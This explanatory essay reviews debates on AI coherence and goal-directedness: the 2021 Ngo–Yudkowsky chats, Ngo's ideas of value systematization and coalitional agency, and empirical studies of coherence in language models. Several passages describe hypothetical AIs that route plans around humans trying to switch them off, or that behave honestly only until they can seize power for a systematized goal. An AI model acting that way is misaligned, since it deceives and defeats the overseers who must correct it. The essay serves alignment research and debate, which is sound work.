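In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of online chats. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moderated, and MIRI published the transcripts. Yudkowsky thought that humanity would survive only if the first builders of AGI used it to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world, and that any AI able to do this would itself be extremely dangerous. Ngo hoped that AIs would become very good at research, including AI safety research, well before they became agentic enough to seize power. He took GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do several reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

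Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that harder problems would need something deeper. He compared Ngo's hope to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. He said that someone who knew enough could build a system with that limit on purpose, but ordinary training would produce one that could drive both. He made a partial exception for mathematics, where he thought a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic might be possible, though he saw no way to save the world with one.

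Yudkowsky called the dangerous skill consequentialism, by which he meant searching possible paths through time for those that lead to high-scoring outcomes. This is broader than the trait on Ngo's list because it doesn't require explicit thought about consequences. When a cat misses a mouse, for example, small changes all over its brain make it more likely to catch the next one, and no single part of the brain needs to be doing the searching.

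Ngo asked whether an AI could write excellent plans for humans to read without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path through time, so planning is consequentialist whoever or whatever does it. Ngo distinguished an AI that works out how someone could reach a goal in a hypothetical situation from an AI that chooses what to say in order to reach its own goals. Yudkowsky accepted that the first kind was possible and might be somewhat safer, but said it would produce the same dangerous plans if given the real world as its hypothetical situation. The distinction still holds, since someone has to supply the situation and carry out the plan, but it would offer little protection if those people couldn't tell what the plan would lead to.

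Soares tried to explain Yudkowsky's view by comparing a good plan to a laser. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, works against itself. A plan that can force events towards a distant target needs all its parts to point the same way, and it must correct its course when it meets an obstacle. Humans who try to switch off the AI are another such obstacle. We would need a plan that gets around every obstacle except us, and Yudkowsky thought training was unlikely to produce one by default.

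Yudkowsky's idea of coherence is close to Ngo's. He talked about the parts of a mind working well together, and about a cat crossing a room without tripping over itself. But he also claimed that any mind that works this way does so because it imperfectly follows one mathematical structure, expected utility, and that the theorems all point to this structure. Ngo had already objected to this step in 2019.

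Ngo tested it again by asking about an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky replied that one could see honour as a way of finding a path through time to a destination. Ngo objected that people often don't think of such things, for example the instinct not to kill, as a means to anything. Yudkowsky said these people were failing to notice their own consequentialism, though he also doubted that an instinct against killing was common to all cultures. The two then discovered that Ngo had thought the agent itself was supposed to see what honour was for, while Yudkowsky had meant someone analysing the agent.

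Yudkowsky's reading of honour is plausible, since a reputation for refusing bribes can be worth more than the bribes. But a clever analyst can find a use for almost any rule after the fact, so the claim needs a test it could fail. Yudkowsky did offer one, observing that if you move a person to new surroundings, she still finds food, so something in her must be steering towards that result. Shah's twitching robot would fail this test. But passing it shows only that a person pursues food in many situations, not that she weighs food, honour and everything else on a single scale.

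### What the theory had predicted

More broadly, Ngo thought Yudkowsky trusted powerful abstractions too much. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could make itself smarter, then use that added intelligence to improve itself further. AI had since advanced a long way without it, mostly through larger networks and more computing power. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism could go wrong in the same way, because abstractions apply less cleanly in the real world than in theory.

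Yudkowsky denied that the abstraction had failed. He said he had been right about what happens once an AI can improve itself, but had overlooked something else that happened first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers. Ngo replied that the original argument relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the abstraction less relevant, and was wrong without it. Yudkowsky accepted this. His concession supports Ngo's case for caution, but it doesn't show what might make consequentialism less relevant.

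When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made in advance, and mentioned economics as a possible source. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since natural selection had shaped humans to survive on the savannah and they had ended up going to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions, not evidence in general.

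Yudkowsky then compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He argued that this is a prediction even though everyone already knew it, because creatures might have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. Ngo agreed, but said that evolutionary theory has also led to new predictions, and that people have often misapplied evolutionary psychology in ways that are hard to detect without such predictions. Yudkowsky also gave the example that if a regulation stops someone from making money, she will look for a way around it. Ngo accepted that fitting what we already know counts in a theory's favour. But he said that people cleverer than either of them had badly overestimated how well a theory fitted old data, and that scientists guard against this by testing predictions made in advance.

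Yudkowsky asked what new predictions probability theory had ever made. Ngo offered most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then count every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a prediction of expected utility theory, including algorithms that decide when to stop searching and accept an offer, though he thought this was too easy a way to win the point. Ngo considered such examples better than nothing but thought they depended on shallow features of the theory.

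Yudkowsky's underlying defence was that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and both are already familiar. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where you make your best guess at which way is north rather than wait for a theory of forests that has passed controlled experiments. He said he wasn't claiming the certainty of thermodynamics. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost mattered a great deal.

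After the transcript came out, Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo had wanted. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, which uses up energy. Wentworth predicted that we could assign a value to each chemical such that, at any given time, a bacterium suppresses reactions that turn more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. If a bacterium didn't suppress them, he expected the apparent waste to serve some purpose we hadn't noticed. If we looked for a purpose and found none, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Wentworth knew of no experiments that had tested this. His example shows that expected utility theory can yield risky predictions when someone specifies what the outcomes are, which in this case are quantities of chemicals. Ngo had been asking since 2019 how to specify the outcomes for an AI.

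Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about everyday evidence. People do want some things more than others and look for ways around obstacles, and a theory that explains this deserves some credit. But most rival accounts of goals, including Ngo's six traits, lead us to expect the same behaviour. We therefore can't use this evidence to tell whether an AI that designs new machines will consistently pursue a single goal, or whether it will be very good at engineering while acting on a mix of habits, rules and local aims.

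In notes that Ngo and Yudkowsky exchanged later that month, Ngo rejected a sharp distinction between shallow pattern-matching and deep intelligence. He argued that a system has to start understanding patterns at a higher level of abstraction to memorise more and more of them, so pattern-matching and intelligence lie on a spectrum. If he is right, there could be a long period in which AIs do valuable research before they become dangerous planners. Soares, who expected a sudden change, thought this was close to the main point of disagreement.

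## 2023 to 2026: how values might become coherent, and agents made of subagents

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo described how an AI that starts out with a mix of habits, rules and local aims could develop a much simpler set of values. He thought this was the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire goals that give it a reason to take over. "Coherent" again has an informal meaning here. An agent's values become more coherent as it comes to treat many of them as cases of a few broad ones, whether or not its preferences obey the axioms.

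### Simplicity against conservatism

In value systematization, an agent learns to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Ngo modelled this process on the way science changes beliefs. Physicists once took Newton's laws to be fundamental, for example, and now treat them as a special case of general relativity. A new scientific theory has to be simple and fit the data. New values have no data to fit, but the agent would like to keep its existing values and goals. Ngo called this preference "conservatism", and it often conflicts with simplicity.

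Ngo's clearest human example of systematizing values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. They may still keep promises, but only because doing so usually makes people better off. This gives them an answer when ordinary rules conflict, but also requires them to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant, so Ngo thought the view appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. Milder cases are common, such as a child who wants to win games and grows into an adult who wants to achieve something big. But people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and Ngo warned against assuming that AIs will be as systematic as moral philosophers.

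Suppose training has rewarded an AI for being honest and obedient, but also for being curious, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources. Ngo would expect it to behave acceptably at first, because seizing power would conflict with many of its values. But power helps with curiosity, tools and resources, so the AI might systematize all three into "gaining power over the world". Honesty would then matter to it only as a means to that goal. Its behaviour might not change until it had a chance to take power, just as a politician might only think seriously about what she wants from office once she has won the election. Systematization can also turn out well. An AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might end up with general benevolence. Ngo was concerned that we can't easily predict or detect which of these will happen.

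One commenter found this less plausible than the usual story, in which an AI wants power only as a means to some other goal, as political campaigners do. Ngo asked what that goal would be. His best guess was whatever training had rewarded, which probably includes curiosity and gathering resources. His prediction therefore depends on how developers train the AI and doesn't rely on the coherence theorems.

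Ngo suggested some pressures for and against values becoming more coherent. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalise well, and developers deliberately strengthen this tendency. But gradient descent tends to change values slowly, and developers may avoid sudden shifts because they make a product unreliable. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is trained further in a setting where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting only money. Ngo thought this narrowing might protect us from an AI that behaves well for the sake of a hidden goal, since a goal that rarely affects its actions could disappear.

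Yudkowsky had warned of AIs that fill the universe with something absurdly simple, such as a certain shape of molecule. Ngo doubted that systematization would go so far, because such a goal would be alien and undesirable to the AI's earlier self, and even a mildly conservative AI would hesitate to adopt it. He expected early AGIs to be more conservative than humans, because human brains have less capacity and less data to learn from, so they need to simplify more. He also argued that what counts as simple depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Even a superintelligence would think about the world at many scales, so "maximising power" might be nearly as simple for it as a pattern of molecules, and much closer to what it wanted before. This is a reason to expect a less bizarre goal but not a safer one, since a power-maximising AI would also be dangerous.

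### Why give up the values you have?

A commenter, Thane, thought an agent would have no reason to do any of this. If you care about three things and discover a fourth that summarises them, you still care about the original three. You might use the summary to make quick decisions, but you would keep checking it against what you want. You would replace your values only if your desire for simplicity were strong enough to overpower them. Thane thought that humans sometimes forget which of their aims were only means, but that an ideal agent never would.

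Ngo replied that Thane was assuming the old values are clear enough to keep. Before Darwin, people could see that animals were well suited to their surroundings, but they mixed this idea up with their theology. After Darwin, they could see that the old concept had never quite made sense, so the new one was more than a useful summary of it. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and against hurting people has no procedure for cases where the two conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. She can keep the rules as they are and leave them undefined in many situations, or systematize them to get answers, which may change her values a lot. Ngo expected highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

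Thane pointed out that people with conflicting rules still pick one, so we could describe them as having two utility functions and maximising the sum. Ngo said this only moved the problem, because nothing has settled how much weight each function gets. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the five. They also believe that it makes no moral difference whether you use a lever or your hands. Adding up their utilities doesn't determine which of these beliefs they should give up.

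Thane then tried a value too simple to be unclear, wanting a particular gear to turn once a minute. Learning what the rest of the machine does would give no reason to stop wanting this. Ngo imagined that the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, so it has no clear boundary. It might then be simpler to care about "the gear that moves the piston", whichever gear that is. Thane thought that someone who made this switch would be finding out what they had valued all along.

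Other commenters asked why conflicts between values need a general solution. People often go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, or add an exception for each conflict they meet, as chess players refine their rules with experience. These objections are harder to answer, because although Ngo gave good reasons to think that an agent with unclear values will have to fill in the gaps, it could do so with many exceptions instead of one broad principle. Which it does will depend on how strongly its training favours simplicity, in a sense that nobody can yet measure. Ngo agreed that his idea was very speculative, but hoped it would help to define even more speculative concepts, including coherence.

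### From one agent to many

In March 2025, Ngo proposed an alternative to the standard model of agents, the expected utility maximiser. He objected that the standard model treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, although agents build both from the same concepts. For example, someone who wants to do God's will and then stops believing in God loses a goal along with a belief. He also objected that the model has agents choose actions because of what they believe, when in practice they often learn what works by trial and error long before they know why it works, as children usually do when they learn to ride a bicycle without a theory of balance.

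Ngo thought active inference, a theory from neuroscience, did better on the first point. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it true. A goal is a prediction too rigid to revise, so someone who "predicts" that she will be warm puts on a coat. But Ngo knew of no way for the theory to describe goals that bargain or compete inside one agent. He wanted a theory that applied equally well to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries.

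Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, models an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate, each made of smaller subagents. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had suggested something similar in the 1980s. Ngo hoped to add the mathematics, and began by asking what would happen if several expected utility maximisers merged.

### Ten cakes

Suppose that Alice and Bob want to merge into a single agent, and that each values every extra cake as much as the last. If the new agent is also an expected utility maximiser, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under assumptions that seem reasonable, that its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. Say there are ten cakes, of which Alice gets *a*. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the new agent's utility is

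0.6*a* + 0.4(10 − *a*) = 4 + 0.2*a*

Every cake that goes to Alice instead of Bob adds 0.2, so Alice gets all ten. If we swap the weights, Bob gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the utility is 5 no matter how the agent divides the cakes. The agent therefore has no preference between a fair split and an unfair one, and even a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to Bob.

Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is halfway between theirs. The loser would also be tempted to break the agreement. Ngo thought the problem was that the merged agent has no way to keep respecting Alice's and Bob's interests separately. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom for a similar reason, since he thinks rational agents should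 be able to commit to being fair.

This argument relies on a particular choice of outcomes, which is what Ngo complained about in 2019. If an outcome includes how the cakes were divided as well as who got them, there is a utility function that favours a fair coin toss. But neither Alice nor Bob cares about fairness for its own sake, so no weighted average of their utility functions produces that function. The example therefore counts against Harsanyi's way of combining agents more than against utility functions in general.

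Another problem is that Alice and Bob can't see each other's utility functions, and either could lie. Ngo therefore expected them to choose an "incentive-compatible" procedure, one that each does best by following. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice divides the cakes into seven and three, Bob will take the seven, so she does best to divide them equally. Subagents could also take charge of different types of decision, vote, or let one of them choose who decides. Ngo thought they would bargain over procedures because they couldn't agree in advance on what to do in every situation.

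### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo also approached the problem from the other direction, starting with an active inference agent and asking how its subagents could disagree without gaining from dishonesty. For predictions, he suggested a market in which subagents trade shares in claims, buying those they think are underpriced and selling those they think are overpriced. A subagent that notices a mistake can profit by correcting it.

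Actions need a different mechanism, because a complex plan only works if one subagent can coordinate all of it. Ngo suggested an auction for the right to carry out a plan and receive whatever reward it earns. A subagent that expects a plan to earn 10 doesn't gain by exaggerating its value and bidding 12.

Neither mechanism can settle what the agent should value, since no later event will show which subagent was right. Ngo suggested settling this by random ballot, where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose one subagent has 60% of the votes and another has 40%, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. If each votes for its favourite, their expected values are 0.6 and 0.4. A compromise worth 0.7 to each would be better for both, so they have a reason to vote for it together. One drawback is that subagents can win larger concessions by starting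 from extreme positions.

Ngo hypothesised that the two approaches converge, and that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often end up with something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. We could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs, and the vote results its goals. As evidence he cited work by Andrew Critch, in which merging agents bet their future influence on their disagreements about the world, much as traders bet in a prediction market. Ngo didn't prove the hypothesis, and described his own work as vague and tentative.

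### Would a good merger be a maximiser after all?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misjudged what Alice would accept. If she really values every cake equally, she should be happy with a merged agent that gives all the cakes to whoever is cheaper to supply. She might get nothing, but if she and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one, both can expect more cake than from an even split. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, weighted averages produce sensible compromises. For example, if Alice and Bob each value cakes at the square root of their number, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 divide ten cakes into about 6.9 for Alice and 3.1 for Bob.

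Ngo accepted all of this, but said that it breaks down once bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob would have a reason to lie about what it costs to supply them. If either learned that they would never get any cake, they would want to leave. An ally of Alice's could also offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her. Ngo thought the standard theory treats these problems as messy details, while he took them as hints that it is missing something. But the square-root example weakens his original argument by showing that the all-or-nothing results came from an unusual assumption about cake, so the case for coalitional agency has to rest on lying and broken promises.

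The commenter cousin_it raised a more general objection. Two AIs that merge should want a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that neither could do better without the other doing worse. Otherwise they would both prefer a different merger. But any merger that achieves this produces an expected utility maximiser, sometimes after a coin toss to decide which one.

Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If each partner makes some decisions without consulting the other, some of their choices will clash, and they could both have done better. They could avoid this by having one partner make every decision, taking the other's wishes into account. But few people would agree to that, because nothing would stop the partner in charge from later ignoring the other's wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for the same reason. Ngo concluded that when agents can only choose mergers they can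 trust, rationality must mean something other than Pareto-optimality.

Another commenter suggested that AIs could solve the problem of trust by building their successor together, with each side checking the successor's code. Ngo thought this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, which neural networks lack. It could also reward an AI for falsely claiming that it gets furious when denied cake, and then modifying itself to make the claim true. The commenter replied that a superintelligence could probably guess what the other AI had originally wanted, but Ngo pointed out that the other AI would be equally good at hiding it. If AIs do find a reliable way to reveal their goals to each other, cousin_it's argument becomes much stronger.

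Another objection was technical, based on what economists call the revelation principle. We can turn any procedure that encourages lying into an honest one by having it collect true answers and convert them into the lies people would have told. If we can always do this, "incentive-compatible" doesn't rule anything out. Ngo would have to specify what counts as part of the procedure, just as he had asked Yudkowsky to specify what counts as an outcome.

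### Stability, and agents without subagents

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen was more concerned with whether the theory would be useful. He wanted a powerful AI to keep pursuing the same known goals even after it discovers new facts and concepts. Conflict between imperfectly rational subagents is hard to predict, so he doubted anyone could show that a coalition would be stable. He granted that no other theory of realistic agents had solved this problem either. His objection is a good reason not to build an AI as a coalition on purpose, but designers will need a theory of coalitions if training produces them anyway.

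A reply to Ngo titled *managed vs unmanaged agency* describes one way a mind might keep its subagents under control. Suppose a part of you that wants caffeine sends another part to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. If you decide on tea, the second part mustn't keep fighting to get you to a coffee shop. The post suggests that minds therefore learn to restrict the subagents they create, and that this makes some goals look like mere means to others. But close control also makes subagents less capable.

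Another researcher, replying to remarks Ngo made at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, denied that capable agents need subagents. A basic chess program has none and just searches for moves that lead to high-scoring positions. The researcher also brought up the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks and behaves like a single jellyfish, and argued that when parts cooperate this closely, we can predict the whole without thinking of the parts as agents.

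Ngo agreed that the division into subagents has to stop somewhere, and he was willing to describe the smallest subagents as maximisers with very limited goals. A subagent for picking up a cup might score 1 if it succeeds in the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. But he thought larger agents have to combine parts that understand the world in different terms. One part may come up with a clever plan, and another may not understand it but still have good reason to expect it to fail. He expected coalitions and ideal maximisers to become alike only when an AI could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. Until then, he thought the coalitional model would better describe even significantly superhuman AIs. He also conceded that the model needs much more mathematics before it counts as a meaningful theory.

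In the longer term, Ngo planned to use this mathematics to look for subagents inside neural networks, map what each one does, and monitor them for signs of lying. He hoped, for instance, that the largest subagents might explain 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and that their parts might explain 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. One commenter expected current networks to be too messy for this. Another replied that if AIs do develop this structure as they become more powerful, we should already be able to find traces of it in language models.

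### Measuring coherence in language models

Two groups have measured coherence. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether models' preferences were complete and transitive, which is part of the formal definition. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Random answers would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, these models chose the option with the highest utility, as estimated from their pairwise choices, over 60% of the time.

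This test avoids Ngo's objection because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and could repeat each question. But it mainly measures models' stated preferences, and a model could consistently rank 500 sentences describing outcomes without trying to bring about any of those outcomes.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. The scale runs from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent. The tasks included science questions and programming, generally with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more inconsistent the longer models reasoned or acted. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest.

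This definition also rules out some behaviour, but only because the testers supply the correct answer. It is unrelated to the axioms, and a low score could reflect either a stable goal or a stable misunderstanding.
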